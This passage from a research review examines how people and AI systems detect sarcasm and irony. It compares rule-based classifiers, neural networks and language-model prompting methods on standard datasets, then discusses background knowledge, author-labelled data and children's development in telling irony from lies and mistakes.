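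3. It discards patterns that occur with only one product, or in both clearly sarcastic and clearly non-sarcastic sentences.
4. It compares a new sentence with each remaining pattern. An exact match scores 1 and a match interrupted by extra words scores 0.1. If only four of a pattern's five parts are present, the score is 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.08. The program also counts exclamation marks, question marks, quotation marks and capitalised words.
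5. It finds the five most similar rated sentences and takes a weighted average of their ratings. A result of 3 or more counts as sarcastic.

Tsur and colleagues reported a precision of 77% and a recall of 83.1% on the reviews. Davidov and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.78 on reviews and 0.83 on tweets. Their test probably overstated the program's performance. For each collection, they sampled 90 sentences it had labeled sarcastic and 90 it had not, so any sarcasm it missed among the many thousands of remaining sentences had little effect on the score.

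They also built a detector that relied on the clash alone. Amazon reviewers have to give a star rating, so this program took the reviews with poor ratings and labelled as sarcastic any sentence with strong praise, such as "great" or "excellent". The patterns did substantially better, which is a problem for the clash view because only the star ratings show what the reviewer really thought. The patterns may have done better partly because sarcasm doesn't have to contain praise. One reviewer called a music player "Defective by design", which is openly negative, and is sarcastic because Apple was famous for its design.

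Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, looked for the clash more directly. They had noticed that many sarcastic tweets put a positive verb next to something most people dislike, as in "I love waiting forever for the doctor." It was difficult to give a program a list of disliked things, so they had the program learn the list, starting from the single word "love". It learned from 35,000 tweets that their writers had tagged #sarcasm or #sarcastic and 140,000 without those hashtags.

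The program first takes the one, two and three words that follow "love" in the tweet about the doctor: "waiting", "waiting forever" and "waiting forever for". A grammatical filter removes the last, which is not a complete activity or state. For each phrase that remains, the program calculates:

score = (sarcastic tweets in which the phrase follows a positive expression) / (all tweets in which it does)

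Suppose that "love waiting" occurs in ten tweets and nine of them have the hashtag. "Waiting" then scores 0.9. A phrase unrelated to sarcasm would score about 0.2, since a fifth of the collection is sarcastic. The program adds at most 20 phrases to its list of negative situations, each of which must occur at least three times and score at least 0.8. Once "waiting" is on the list, the program drops "waiting forever" as redundant.

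The program then works in the other direction. If other sarcastic tweets contain "enjoy waiting", "enjoy" becomes a candidate for the list of positive expressions, which the program can use to find more negative situations. It continues until no new phrase scores highly enough. Riloff and colleagues ended up with 239 negative situations, 26 positive verb phrases and 20 expressions like "is great". Searching for pairs of these improved recall, the share of sarcastic tweets that the program found.

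The list of situations also shows how such a program goes wrong. It includes "being home", which the program picked up from tweets about being home alone. If somebody writes "I love being home" after a month in hospital, the sentence matches the pattern even though the writer means it.

Bamman and Smith (2015) added information about the person who wrote the tweet and the conversation around it. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among those in which such information made classification more accurate. A program could use the information without working out anyone's intention, for instance by learning that some people are sarcastic more often than others.

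### Neural classifiers

Neural networks replaced most of these hand-made features. A network learns from labelled texts what to look for, so nobody has to point it to hashtags or the word "love". SemEval-2018 Task 3, a competition on irony in tweets, was a common test. Its organisers collected tweets with the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm and #not, and people then checked the labels.

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) later compared several generations of networks on this dataset. A convolutional network, which picks out short phrases, classified 64.0% of the tweets correctly. A network that processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards, reached 66.4%. BERT and RoBERTa, which were first trained on large amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text, reached 69.6% and 75.0%.

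One network in the comparison, DC-Net-RoBERTa, applies the clash view directly by estimating the literal and implied sentiment of a text separately and comparing them to detect a conflict. It scored 81.7% against plain RoBERTa's 80.7% on IAC-V2, a collection of posts from online debates, but 70.9% against 75.0% on the SemEval tweets. RoBERTa may already have learned to detect such conflicts, or it may have relied on something else that worked as well.

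### Language models and the SarcasmBench comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven large language models, which can label a text without special training. Across six datasets, they concluded that the models still did worse than trained classifiers. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the eleven, beat RoBERTa on some datasets but did far worse on iSarcasmEval, where writers labelled their own texts and only about one text in seven is sarcastic. Even with two labelled examples in the prompt, its F1 there was 52.3, against RoBERTa's 63.5.

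Comparing the F1 scores is not quite fair, because the language models' scores are for the sarcastic class alone, while RoBERTa's appear to be averages over both classes. In accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo with two examples was level with RoBERTa on iSarcasmEval (79.3% against 78.9%) but clearly behind on IAC-V2 (74.5% against 80.7%).

GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 3-8B both labelled too many texts in iSarcasmEval as sarcastic. GPT-4 Turbo found 89.5% of the sarcastic texts, but only 37% of the texts it called sarcastic were. LLaMA 3-8B, a much smaller model, found all of them when given no examples, but its precision was 12.8%, about what a detector would get by calling every text sarcastic. Some of these false positives may have occurred because the models, unlike a classifier trained on the dataset, had not learned how rare sarcasm is there.

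### Telling a model how to look

Zhang and colleagues found that asking models to reason before answering did not help, and suggested that people recognise sarcasm holistically and not by logical steps. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, tested this idea with four new methods:

- **Chain of contradiction** asks the model for the surface sentiment of a text, then for its true intention, and then whether the two match. If they don't, the text is probably sarcastic.
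- **Graph of cues** lets the model choose which of ten cues to examine next, such as punctuation, topic or emotional words, until it is confident enough to answer.
- **Bagging of cues** gives the model several random selections of cues, gets an answer for each and takes a majority vote.
- **Tensor of cues** combines the model's internal representations of wording, context and emotion mathematically. It needs access to the inside of the model and training on labelled texts.

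The first two go step by step, while the others do not. The scores are macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two classes), averaged again over four datasets:

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 67.8 | 73.3 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| General request to reason in steps | 55.7 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| Chain of contradiction | 70.7 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
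| Graph of cues | 67.0 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Bagging of cues | 66.8 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.9 |
| Tensor of cues | not tested | not tested | 65.2 | 68.4 |

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that these results are inconclusive. The two stronger models did best with a stepwise method, while the two weaker ones did best with a holistic one. Tensor of cues is also the only method that learned from labelled texts, which could explain its lead even if holism made no difference.

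Chain of contradiction roughly turns the clash view into instructions, although its second step concerns intention. It raised GPT-4o's score by three points and Claude's by one and a half, but did not raise the small models' scores. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) tried it on GPT-4.1-mini, and the average score fell from 0.730 to 0.712. Capable models may already compare words with facts when simply asked whether a text is sarcastic.

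Yao and colleagues also removed one type of cue at a time. The score for bagging of cues with Claude fell from 70.3 to 50.3 when they told the model to ignore wording and punctuation, but only to 67.4 when they told it to ignore context. If the method depended on comparing words with facts, ignoring context should have lowered the score more.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, based their prompts on theories of irony. The first has the model work out what the speaker implies, what she thinks, whether the two agree and whether she is pretending to have a certain attitude. The second has it review this analysis, including the speaker's intent and pretence, before it answers. The results give the mind-reading view mixed support. With GPT-4o, accuracy on the SemEval tweets rose from 64.0% for a plain question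 to 86.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with these prompts (81.5%) than with chain of contradiction (82.3%). Lee and colleagues also changed several things at once, so GPT-4o may have benefited as much from reviewing its analysis, or from the questions about tone and literal meaning, as from those about the speaker. *The Register Gap* (2026) reports that an extension of the method, which also retrieves relevant information, improved macro-F1 by up to 9.87%.

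### Dividing the work among agents

Other researchers split the task among "agents", each of which is a language model with a single job. Inoshita and Mizuno's system, WM-SAR, has one agent rate the literal meaning of a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Another imagines a situation in which someone might have written the text, and a third rates how people would normally judge that situation, on the same scale. The clash is a subtraction:

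*D* = *M* − *E*

where *M* is the rating of the words and *E* the rating of the situation. If the soprano's "superb" gets 0.9 and a bad performance gets −0.7, *D* is 1.6. The system also records whether *M* and *E* have opposite signs. Another agent considers the speaker's emotions and intentions and gives a score *T*, from 0 to 1, for how well the text fits a sarcastic intention. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learns from labelled texts how to combine these numbers into a probability.

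This design allows the clash and the intention to be removed separately. Removing *T* lowered performance substantially on all three datasets, while removing the size of the clash lowered it less. Removing the record of opposite signs made little difference on the SemEval tweets. *T* and quantities calculated from it also had the largest weights in the final decision. Inoshita and Mizuno conclude that sarcasm cannot be reduced to a reversal of sentiment, and that working out the speaker's intention is essential.

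That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Asking a language model how well a text fits a sarcastic intention is very close to asking whether the text is sarcastic. GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind all the agents, had an average macro-F1 of 0.730 when the researchers asked it that directly, compared with 0.750 for the complete system. Removing *T* may have hurt performance mainly because it removed the model's own judgment. The experiment doesn't show whether the model reached that judgment by considering the speaker or by detecting a clash or a familiar turn of phrase. The two-point gain could also come from logistic regression, which adapted to each dataset while the plain model did not.

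WM-SAR's mistakes also show that a program can't detect a clash with facts it doesn't have. For example, it classified "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness" as sincere. The agent had only the sentence to work from, so it generated a situation in which the praise was appropriate. The words and the situation both scored 0.80, which made *D* zero, and *T* was only 0.10.

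RAM-SD, the system of Zhou and colleagues, makes less use of the speaker. It retrieves three sarcastic and three non-sarcastic texts that resemble the new one, and a planning agent then chooses which other agents to use. These examine literal meaning, rhetoric, expectations, background knowledge, resemblance to the examples, and incongruity, a broader term for a clash. No agent is specifically assigned to work out what the speaker believes. Detecting incongruity helped, but not much more than the other components tested. Removing the incongruity agent lowered the average macro-F1 by 3.09 points, from 77.74 to 74.65, while removing the planner lowered it by 3.27 points, the retrieved examples by 2.69, the rhetoric agent by 2.57 and the knowledge agent by 2.43.

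### The best scores so far

The highest accuracies that these 2025 and 2026 studies report on the usual collections of text are:

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 Task 3 | Tweets | 86.7% | Lee and colleagues' prompts |
| IAC-V2 | Online debates | 80.1% | RAM-SD |
| MUStARD | Television dialogue | 79.4% | Lee and colleagues' prompts |
| IAC-V1 | Online debates | 74.8% | RAM-SD |

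Zhou and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 87.10 for RAM-SD on SemEval, which would put it ahead of Lee and colleagues' 83.18. But they report an accuracy of 86.30%, and with two classes macro-F1 can never be higher than accuracy. Some of Lee and colleagues' figures have the same problem, so accuracy is the safer comparison, and the two methods are nearly level on it.

Even accuracy is hard to compare across papers. CAF-I, an earlier multi-agent system, scored 80.7% on SemEval in Zhou and colleagues' comparison but 65.7% in Inoshita and Mizuno's, which divided the data differently. All four results in the table come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models may well do better.

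The task is still hard when models are also given sound and pictures. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tests models on two video collections, MUStARD++ and MCSD. The best model without special training had macro-F1 scores of 63.13 and 64.53, lower than the best older classifiers (70.14 and 73.68). A smaller model trained for the task reached 72.13 and 77.09.

### Where a clash detector should fail

A program that relies on a clash between words and facts will probably do well on clear cases of irony, but it will probably also mistake lies and honest errors for irony. It will probably miss irony that involves no clash, too. Inoshita and Mizuno themselves warn that a large *D* may indicate exaggeration, humour or deception.

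| Remark | Does it clash with the facts? | Answer of a clash detector | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb", after a bad night that both singers heard | Yes | Ironic | Being ironic |
| "Superb", to a tenor who heard only himself | Yes | Ironic | Telling a comforting lie |
| "Superb", from a soprano who couldn't hear the wrong notes | Yes | Ironic | Making an honest mistake |
| "That aria lasted a thousand years" | Yes | Ironic | Exaggerating |
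| "Love The Cover", as the title of a hostile book review | No | Sincere | Being ironic |

The last remark comes from the Amazon reviews that Davidov and colleagues studied. The reviewer may well have liked the cover. The joke depends on the proverb "Don't judge a book by its cover."

Reported errors only partly fit these predictions. Yao and colleagues found that three of their four methods gave more false alarms than misses, often on texts with exaggeration, negative information, rhetorical devices or harmful words. The view predicts false alarms on exaggeration, which clashes with the facts without being ironic, but harmful words need not clash with anything. False alarms made up 97.4% of RAM-SD's errors on the SemEval tweets. Zhou and colleagues say hashtags and mentions of other users made sincere tweets look sarcastic. On IAC-V2 and MUStARD, most of RAM-SD's errors were misses.

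The datasets also test the most important cases poorly, because their labels group lies and honest mistakes with other texts that are not sarcastic. Matched stories about the singers can separate these cases by changing only what the soprano thinks the tenor knows. On the clash view, that change should not affect how ironic a reader finds her remark.

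## The view that missed irony comes from missing background knowledge

Both views so far assume that the tenor knows how the evening went. Suppose a stagehand arrives in time to hear the soprano say "Tonight we gave a superb performance", but too late to hear the singing. He can't compare her words with the performance, so he has no reason to doubt that she means them and will probably congratulate her. On the third view, much irony is missed because the listener lacks the fact, the social norm or the familiarity with the speaker needed to recognize it.

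In the worked example based on Kao and Goodman's model, the listener recognized the irony of "amazing" when he could see the storm, but not when he knew nothing about the weather where the speaker was. He reasoned about the speaker in the same way both times.

This view is compatible with either of the other accounts of how people recognise irony, since inferring what a speaker thinks and detecting a clash both require background knowledge. It differs from them on what a failure to recognise irony shows.

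### Irony and its communities

The literary theorist Linda Hutcheon argued in *Irony's Edge* (1994) that irony relies heavily on knowledge shared within "discursive communities". In her account, a listener moves rapidly between what the speaker said and what the speaker left unsaid, and the two together convey a judgement. She rejected the definition of irony as saying the opposite of what one means. A listener who doesn't share the speaker's context may miss the unsaid part, and the misunderstanding can cause offence because irony conveys a judgement.

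Hutcheon gives the example of an art show in Germany where she missed the artist's ironies. She went back after living in the country for several years and understood much more of the show. She probably hadn't become much better at inferring what people intend in the meantime, though a second visit to any exhibition helps, and by then she may have been looking for irony.

### Email and the missing tone of voice

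Speakers often fail to notice when their audience lacks something it needs to understand them. Justin Kruger and colleagues reported five experiments on this in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005). In one experiment, students sent a partner serious and sarcastic statements on everyday topics, either by email or as a voice recording. Senders expected their partners to identify the tone nearly 80% of the time with either method. Partners who heard a recording were right almost 75% of the time, but those who read an email were right only a little over half the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

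Two of the experiments suggest that the senders were egocentric, meaning that they found it hard to set their own perspective aside. A writer who means a sentence sarcastically "hears" it that way when she rereads it, and forgets that her reader won't. Here the writer misjudged the reader's mind. The readers lacked a tone of voice, which isn't background knowledge, but a speaker whose audience lacks either one may intend sarcasm that the audience could not have recognised.

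### Asking the authors

Most sarcasm datasets take their labels from hashtags or from readers. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, went to the authors instead, so that they could separate intended sarcasm, which the author meant, from perceived sarcasm, which readers see. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had already posted. Each author also had to explain why the first tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to make the same point plainly. A linguist then threw out sarcastic tweets with unclear or unjustified explanations. The 1,236 responses yielded 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. ("Sarcastic" here includes satire, exaggeration and rhetorical questions.)

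One tweet thanked somebody for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". According to the explanation, a writer at a book signing had berated the tweeter for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch. A stranger who reads the tweet as a fan's thanks misreads the intent, but it is hard to see how any amount of skill would have prevented the mistake.

Oprea and Magdy had three people other than the writer judge each of the 459 tweets in their test set, and took the majority answer. These readers recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets and saw sarcasm in 50 whose writers had not intended any, for an F1 of 0.616. Agreement between pairs of readers was also low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

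Classifiers did far worse. The best, a network called MIARN that looks for incongruous combinations of words, had an F1 of 0.874 on a collection of tweets labelled by hashtag, but 0.364 on iSarcasm. Dense-LSTM scored 0.666 on the SemEval tweets and 0.318 on iSarcasm. Labelling every tweet in the iSarcasm test sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.319.

Oprea and Magdy concluded that earlier datasets might be biased or too obvious. That is plausible, but iSarcasm differs from them in more than its labels. Sarcasm is rarer in iSarcasm than in the SemEval collection, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because a third network's score fell to 0.286 from 0.788 on a set of Reddit comments, only about one in five of which were sarcastic. Dataset size may also have contributed to that drop, since a network learns less from a small collection,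 and iSarcasm has 4,484 tweets, compared with 103,135 comments in the Reddit set.

Sarcasm hashtags are a poor substitute for asking authors whether they meant to be sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy re-examined 1,832 tweets from a dataset by Riloff and colleagues, whose annotators judged tweets with the sarcasm hashtags removed. The annotators labelled 58% of the originally tagged tweets non-sarcastic. Some of the people who wrote those tweets may have been discussing sarcasm ("#sarcasm annoys me!"), while others may have added the tag because they feared nobody would notice the sarcasm without it. No tweet in iSarcasm has such a tag.

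### People against machines

If missing knowledge is the main problem, people should struggle with strangers' sarcasm too. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, compared people with the winning programs from iSarcasmEval, a competition on author-labelled texts in English and Arabic. Five native speakers judged each text. The English results were:

| | People (majority of five) | Best program in 2022 |
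|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts found, out of 200 | 161 | 128 |
| False alarms, out of 1,200 other texts | 164 | 95 |
| F1 | 0.613 | 0.605 |

The two F1 scores are nearly the same, but the mistakes are different. People found more of the sarcasm but also mislabeled more of the other texts as sarcastic, so just over half of the texts they called sarcastic were not meant to be. Individual readers, whose labels were not combined by a vote, had an F1 of only 0.523.

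Abu Farha and colleagues then sorted the sarcastic texts by what made them sarcastic or hard to recognise. They judged that 50 texts required context about the speaker and 31 required knowledge of the world. These two groups include 27 of the 39 sarcastic texts that people missed, or 69%. Both people and the program missed "Biden is a great President like none other we have had", which is sarcastic only if the author dislikes Biden. In another part of the study, the program missed the sarcasm in a tweet about a gorgeous day in "sunny Accrington", an English town where the weather is typically wet and windy.

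People missed a third of the texts in these two categories, compared with a tenth of the rest. The program missed 54% of the texts in these categories and 23% of the rest. This is good evidence for the view, but the researchers drew up the categories after a first look at the errors, so they may have decided that a text needed more context because everybody got it wrong. They also didn't sort the false alarms this way, although people made four times as many false alarms as misses. Some false alarms probably come from missing context too. For example, one of the sincere texts that people took for sarcasm was "good for her".

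In the Arabic test, human annotators missed 8 of the 21 sarcastic texts that used words from a particular dialect, while the winning program missed one. The program used a network trained on a billion tweets, and Abu Farha and colleagues think it had been exposed to more of some dialects than the annotators had. The program is unlikely to have understood the writers' intentions better than other Arabic speakers did. However, it labelled texts sarcastic more readily, with 249 false alarms to the annotators' 101, and that would also have reduced its misses.

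Both studies also gave people very little context, so it matters whether more would have helped. In *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli showed people and language models replies to dialogue prompts with a long context, a short one or none. Both generally did better with context, but people did no better with the long version than with the short one. This is compatible with the view, since a few sentences may supply the one fact that matters, and ten more may add nothing about the speaker's politics or her opinion of Accrington.

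### Newer models

These machine scores are now out of date. Even the 2022 program combined three networks that researchers had to train on labelled texts. Later models that needed no such training gave mixed results. GPT-4 Turbo classified too much text as sarcastic in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, while Jang and Frassinelli's generative models matched speakers' labels better than observers' labels.

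Researchers often test newer models on other collections. *SEVADE* (2025) presents a multi-agent sarcasm detector and compares it with systems including GPT-5, but its four datasets are the usual online debates, tweets and television dialogue. Their labels depend on other people's judgements, so a high score would not show that GPT-5 recovers what authors meant. The 2019 and 2022 results don't justify predicting that it would fail, either. Current models were trained on vastly more text than MIARN was, and on this view that alone should help them with the Accrington example, though not with the book signing.

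### Sarcasm from somewhere else

Comparing annotators from different countries also tests this view, because they know different things without being better or worse at inferring intent. Oprea and Magdy describe a 2016 study by Aditya Joshi and colleagues in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. The Indian linguists also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did, although only the Indians had professional training in language.

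Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *BESSTIE*, built a collection of Australian, British and Indian English from Google reviews and Reddit comments. They trained nine language models on each variety and tested them for sarcasm on the Reddit comments:

| Variety | Share of comments that are sarcastic | Agreement between two native annotators (kappa) | Average macro-F1 of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
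| Australian | 42% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| British | 22% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Indian | 13% | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Srirag and colleagues stress that the models did worst on Indian English, but the gap between Indian and British English is only 0.02. The three varieties also rank in the same order by score as by share of sarcastic comments. The models learned from roughly 740 sarcastic Australian comments and about 220 each from Britain and India, which could explain Australia's lead even if culture played no part.

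A second result supports the view better. When Srirag and colleagues trained the model Mistral on one variety, it got worse at detecting sarcasm in the others, more so than at judging whether a text was positive or negative. They take this to mean that sarcasm depends on local language and culture. Mistral may also have learned how common sarcasm is in one country and applied that rate elsewhere.

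They also examined a sample of Mistral's mistakes on both tasks. The 90 Indian texts contained 97 features of dialect, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. Only 14 of the 213 texts needed additional context. This suggests that the model had more trouble with the language than with missing facts, but it isn't clear that dialect caused the errors, because there is no similar count for the texts it got right. Slang is a likely source of trouble too. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) found that models' ability to produce Australian and Indian slang differed markedly from their ability to pick out the right expression, so a model can succeed with a local phrase on one task and fail on the other.

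The most direct test is to supply the missing knowledge. *Nek Minit* (2025) describes an experiment with 150 sarcastic texts each from Australian, Indian and American English. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.97 on the American texts, 0.70 on the Australian and 0.59 on the Indian. Letting it search the web raised the Indian score to 0.85, which fits the view. But a prompt that told the model to reason about the implied meaning, without giving it new facts, raised the Indian score to 0.91. Perhaps Gemma already had most of the knowledge and wasn't using it.

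Or perhaps both changes just made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic". Every text in the experiment was sarcastic, so a model that always gave that answer would have had a perfect detection score. The American texts also came from a different collection, and their sarcasm may have been more obvious.

### What a score measures

When readers and authors disagree about whether a text is sarcastic, a detector can't match both. A detector that recovered every author's intention in the iSarcasm test would get an F1 of only 0.616 against the readers' labels, because the 26 sarcastic tweets that readers missed would count as false alarms and the 50 they wrongly labeled sarcastic would count as misses. A detector that copied the readers' mistakes would score 1. A higher score on a dataset with readers' labels may therefore mean better agreement with annotators and a worse grasp of intent.

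Abu Farha and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid third-party labels when the author's intention matters. Oprea and Magdy acknowledge that the audience's interpretation matters for some purposes, such as detecting hate speech. Authors' labels suit a test of intent better, but a test that uses them marks a reader wrong for failing to guess what happened at a book signing. It then measures skill and background knowledge together, and a low score could come from a lack of either. The same doubt applies to people who believe satirical news, since they may never have heard of the publication.

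Defenders of the other two views can reply that researchers can use matched stories instead of strangers' tweets. The stories can state all the relevant facts about the evening, so a missing fact about it can't explain why someone misreads the soprano. A story still leaves some background unstated, such as that "superb" is high praise and that singers would rather sing well. Comparing two versions of the story solves most of this problem. If a model calls the remark ironic when both singers heard the wrong notes, it evidently knows enough about praise and opera. If it also calls the remark ironic when the soprano thinks the tenor didn't hear them, missing background knowledge can't explain the mistake.

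## How children learn to tell irony from lies and mistakes

Psychologists used matched stories with children decades before anyone tried them on language models. Children are useful for testing the mind-reading view because they acquire different skills at different ages. If a listener needs second-order beliefs to tell irony from a lie, a child who can't yet work out what the speaker thinks the listener knows should fail to do so, even if the child understands every word and knows all the facts.

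### Four things to work out

These are the steps to understanding the soprano's "superb", with the usual age for each:

| What the child works out | Reading it rules out | Usual age |
|---|---|---|
| The remark is false | Sincere and true | By about 4 in simple stories |
| The speaker knows that it is false | Mistake | About 4 |
| The speaker thinks the listener knows too | Lie | Between 5 and 8 |
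| The speaker has a certain attitude | None | From 3 or 4 to well past 8, depending on the test |

In the 1980s, Heinz Wimmer, Josef Perner and colleagues studied how children tell mistakes from lies. *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* (Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg, 2003) says children can do this at around four, when they also begin to understand that somebody can be wrong about the facts. Both skills depend on first-order beliefs, so it makes sense that they appear together.

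The ages reported for understanding the speaker's attitude vary most, partly because researchers ask about different things. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (2023) treats recognising the speaker's dismissive attitude as central to irony. It argues that this takes "epistemic vigilance", or checking both information and the people it comes from, which involves both first-order and second-order reasoning. But a child who has just seen a boy ignore his mother can guess that she is angry without such checking.

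### Lie or joke?

Winner and Leekam, in *Distinguishing Irony from Deception* (1991), distinguished the two by the speaker's second-order intention, meaning what she intends the listener to believe. Sullivan, Winner and Hopfield, in *How Children Tell a Lie from a Joke* (1995), focused instead on what the speaker knows about the listener's knowledge, and designed a task to test whether children could use it.

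In each story, a child has neglected a chore and an adult knows it. The child then says something untrue, such as "I did a great job cleaning up my room." In the lie version he doesn't realise that the adult has found out, and in the joke version he does. Sullivan and colleagues had the experimenter deliver the remark in a neutral tone, so that nobody could pass by listening to the voice. One of their stories is about a boy called Frank who hasn't cleaned up his dishes. The experimenter asks:

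1. Did Frank's grandfather see that he hadn't cleaned up?
2. Does Frank know that his grandfather saw the dirty dishes?
3. Does Frank know that his grandfather knows he didn't do it?
4. Was Frank lying or just kidding?
5. How can you tell?

Children who fail the task treat the two versions alike, as a clash detector would. They usually call both remarks lies. They have noticed that the words are false but don't use what Frank knows to decide why he said them.

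Sullivan, Winner and Hopfield concluded that a child needs to understand second-order knowledge to tell lies from jokes. They call this understanding necessary but not sufficient, because in most studies of this kind, children understand the relevant mental states about two years before they can make the distinction.

The two-year gap is good evidence that second-order ability is not sufficient for telling lies from jokes, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, because children learn many things before they can tell the two apart and don't need all of them for the task. A more informative test is to look for children who pass the lie-or-joke question but fail the second-order one. Sullivan and colleagues gave the task to 39 young people with developmental disorders, and none of them showed that pattern.

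Even that result is partly due to the design. The two versions differ only in what Frank knows, so a child who can't keep track of that mostly has to guess, though he might get by with a cruder rule, such as "it's a joke if they both saw the dishes and each other". The task shows that second-order knowledge helps when a story contains no other clues. Outside the laboratory, a child may also have the speaker's face, her tone and long experience of her sense of humour.

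### Why the ages vary so much

*Wonderful! We've just missed the bus*, a study of irony in families, cites older experiments in which 13-year-olds often failed to understand irony and newer ones in which three- and four-year-olds showed some understanding. The results probably differ more because of the tests than because of the children.

Köder and Falkum (2021), in *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children*, gave one of the easier tests to 183 Norwegian children aged three to eight. In one story, a mother tells Emil to tidy his room. In the ironic version, he leaves it in a mess and she says, "That's great! You have really tidied up!" The experimenter then asks how she feels inside, and the child chooses a happy or an angry face. When the mother was ironic, three-year-olds did worse than chance, and four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance. Six-year-olds were mostly right, and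 seven- and eight-year-olds did nearly as well as adults.

Köder and Falkum also tracked the children's eyes. Children aged three to five looked at the angry face more while a mother spoke ironically than while a mother used the same words as sincere praise. The difference disappeared around the end of the sentence. Köder and Falkum conclude that young children are not naively mistaking irony for sincere praise.

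That interpretation may credit the children with too much. They had already heard that Emil disobeyed, so they had reason to expect his mother to be angry before she spoke. Their gaze may show only that they understood the messy room, and their final choices may show only that her cheerful words changed their minds. A similar doubt applies to the six-year-olds' success, because a child who ignored the mother's words would also choose the right face. Children can pass the test without any belief about what she thinks Emil knows.

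Köder and Falkum also varied what the child in the story had done wrong. Four- and five-year-olds did better when he broke a moral norm, such as not hurting people, than when he broke a social rule or went against a parent's preference in clothes. This fits the echoic theory's emphasis on norms, but a serious offence also makes anger easier to guess.

Some children heard the irony in a flat, deadpan voice and others in an exaggerated, parodic one. The tone made no difference to which face they chose, although Köder and Falkum had thought the parodic voice might help because children play pretend games from an early age. Children looked at the angry face slightly more after hearing the parodic voice, but this effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between stories.

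Four-year-olds can do well on irony tests when researchers ask about meaning in an accessible way. In *Children's Comprehension of Irony*, Banasik-Jemielniak and Bokus (2019) tested 231 Polish children aged four to six, and all three age groups scored high. The only significant difference was between the four- and six-year-olds. Children do less well when researchers ask for reasons. In *Mom said it in quotation marks*, Garfinkel, Rowe and colleagues asked 46 eight-year-olds why a speaker had been ironic, and only 37% gave an explanation that showed knowledge of how people use irony. Such a test can underestimate a child's comprehension because, as Nakassis and Snedeker point out, a listener can understand irony without being conscious of how the language works.

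Children may produce irony before they pass any of these tests. In *Playing with Expectations*, Airenti (2016) collected examples from parents. A three-year-old girl saw her mother drop and break two glasses, and told her she was really good at doing the dishes. During a downpour, a four-year-old girl suggested going to the beach because the weather was so fine. Airenti argues that young children can play with other people's expectations before they have a fully developed theory of mind. She acknowledges that it is difficult to know how much the girls meant by their remarks. Parents are also more likely to remember a remark that seems witty than the many times a child said something similar for no reason.

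### What children think when they miss the irony

In *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026) asked 168 children separate questions about three parts of an ironic remark. A girl called Xiaohong has built a house of blocks, and a boy called Xiaoming adds one more. In the literal story, the house looks even better, and Xiaohong tells him, "You did a great job." In one ironic story, she uses the same words after the house collapses. In another, she says, "Thank you very much."

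The children said whether Xiaohong was satisfied with Xiaoming, whether she was praising or criticising him, and why she had said it. The researchers accepted an explanation if it identified the irony or at least mentioned her anger or her tone. The percentages are for the two ironic stories together:

| Age group | Recognised that she was dissatisfied | Recognised the criticism | Gave an acceptable explanation |
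|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 42% | 2% |
| 7 | 52% | 44% | 19% |
| 8 | 75% | 59% | 16% |
| 10 | 85% | 83% | 40% |

The first two questions had only two possible answers each, so the youngest children's scores are fairly close to what guessing would produce. But they probably weren't all guessing. Across the four age groups, 152 of the 168 children gave the same answer about Xiaohong's mood in both ironic stories, while children who guessed would have given matching answers only about half the time.

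In 43 of the 45 cases where children recognised only the speaker's criticism or only her dissatisfaction, they recognised the dissatisfaction. So a rough sense of her attitude came before an understanding of what she meant, even though the table of four steps lists attitude last. As with Emil's mother, a child can tell that the speaker is dissatisfied from the ruined house alone.

Zhao and colleagues then examined the children's mistakes. They reasoned that if second-order beliefs were the main problem, children should mostly mistake irony for deception. The children understood deception well, as 43 of the 48 youngest and all the older ones correctly interpreted a separate story in which somebody tried to mislead a listener. Yet only 62 of the 280 answers that fell short of full understanding (22%) described Xiaohong as hiding her feelings or avoiding open criticism.

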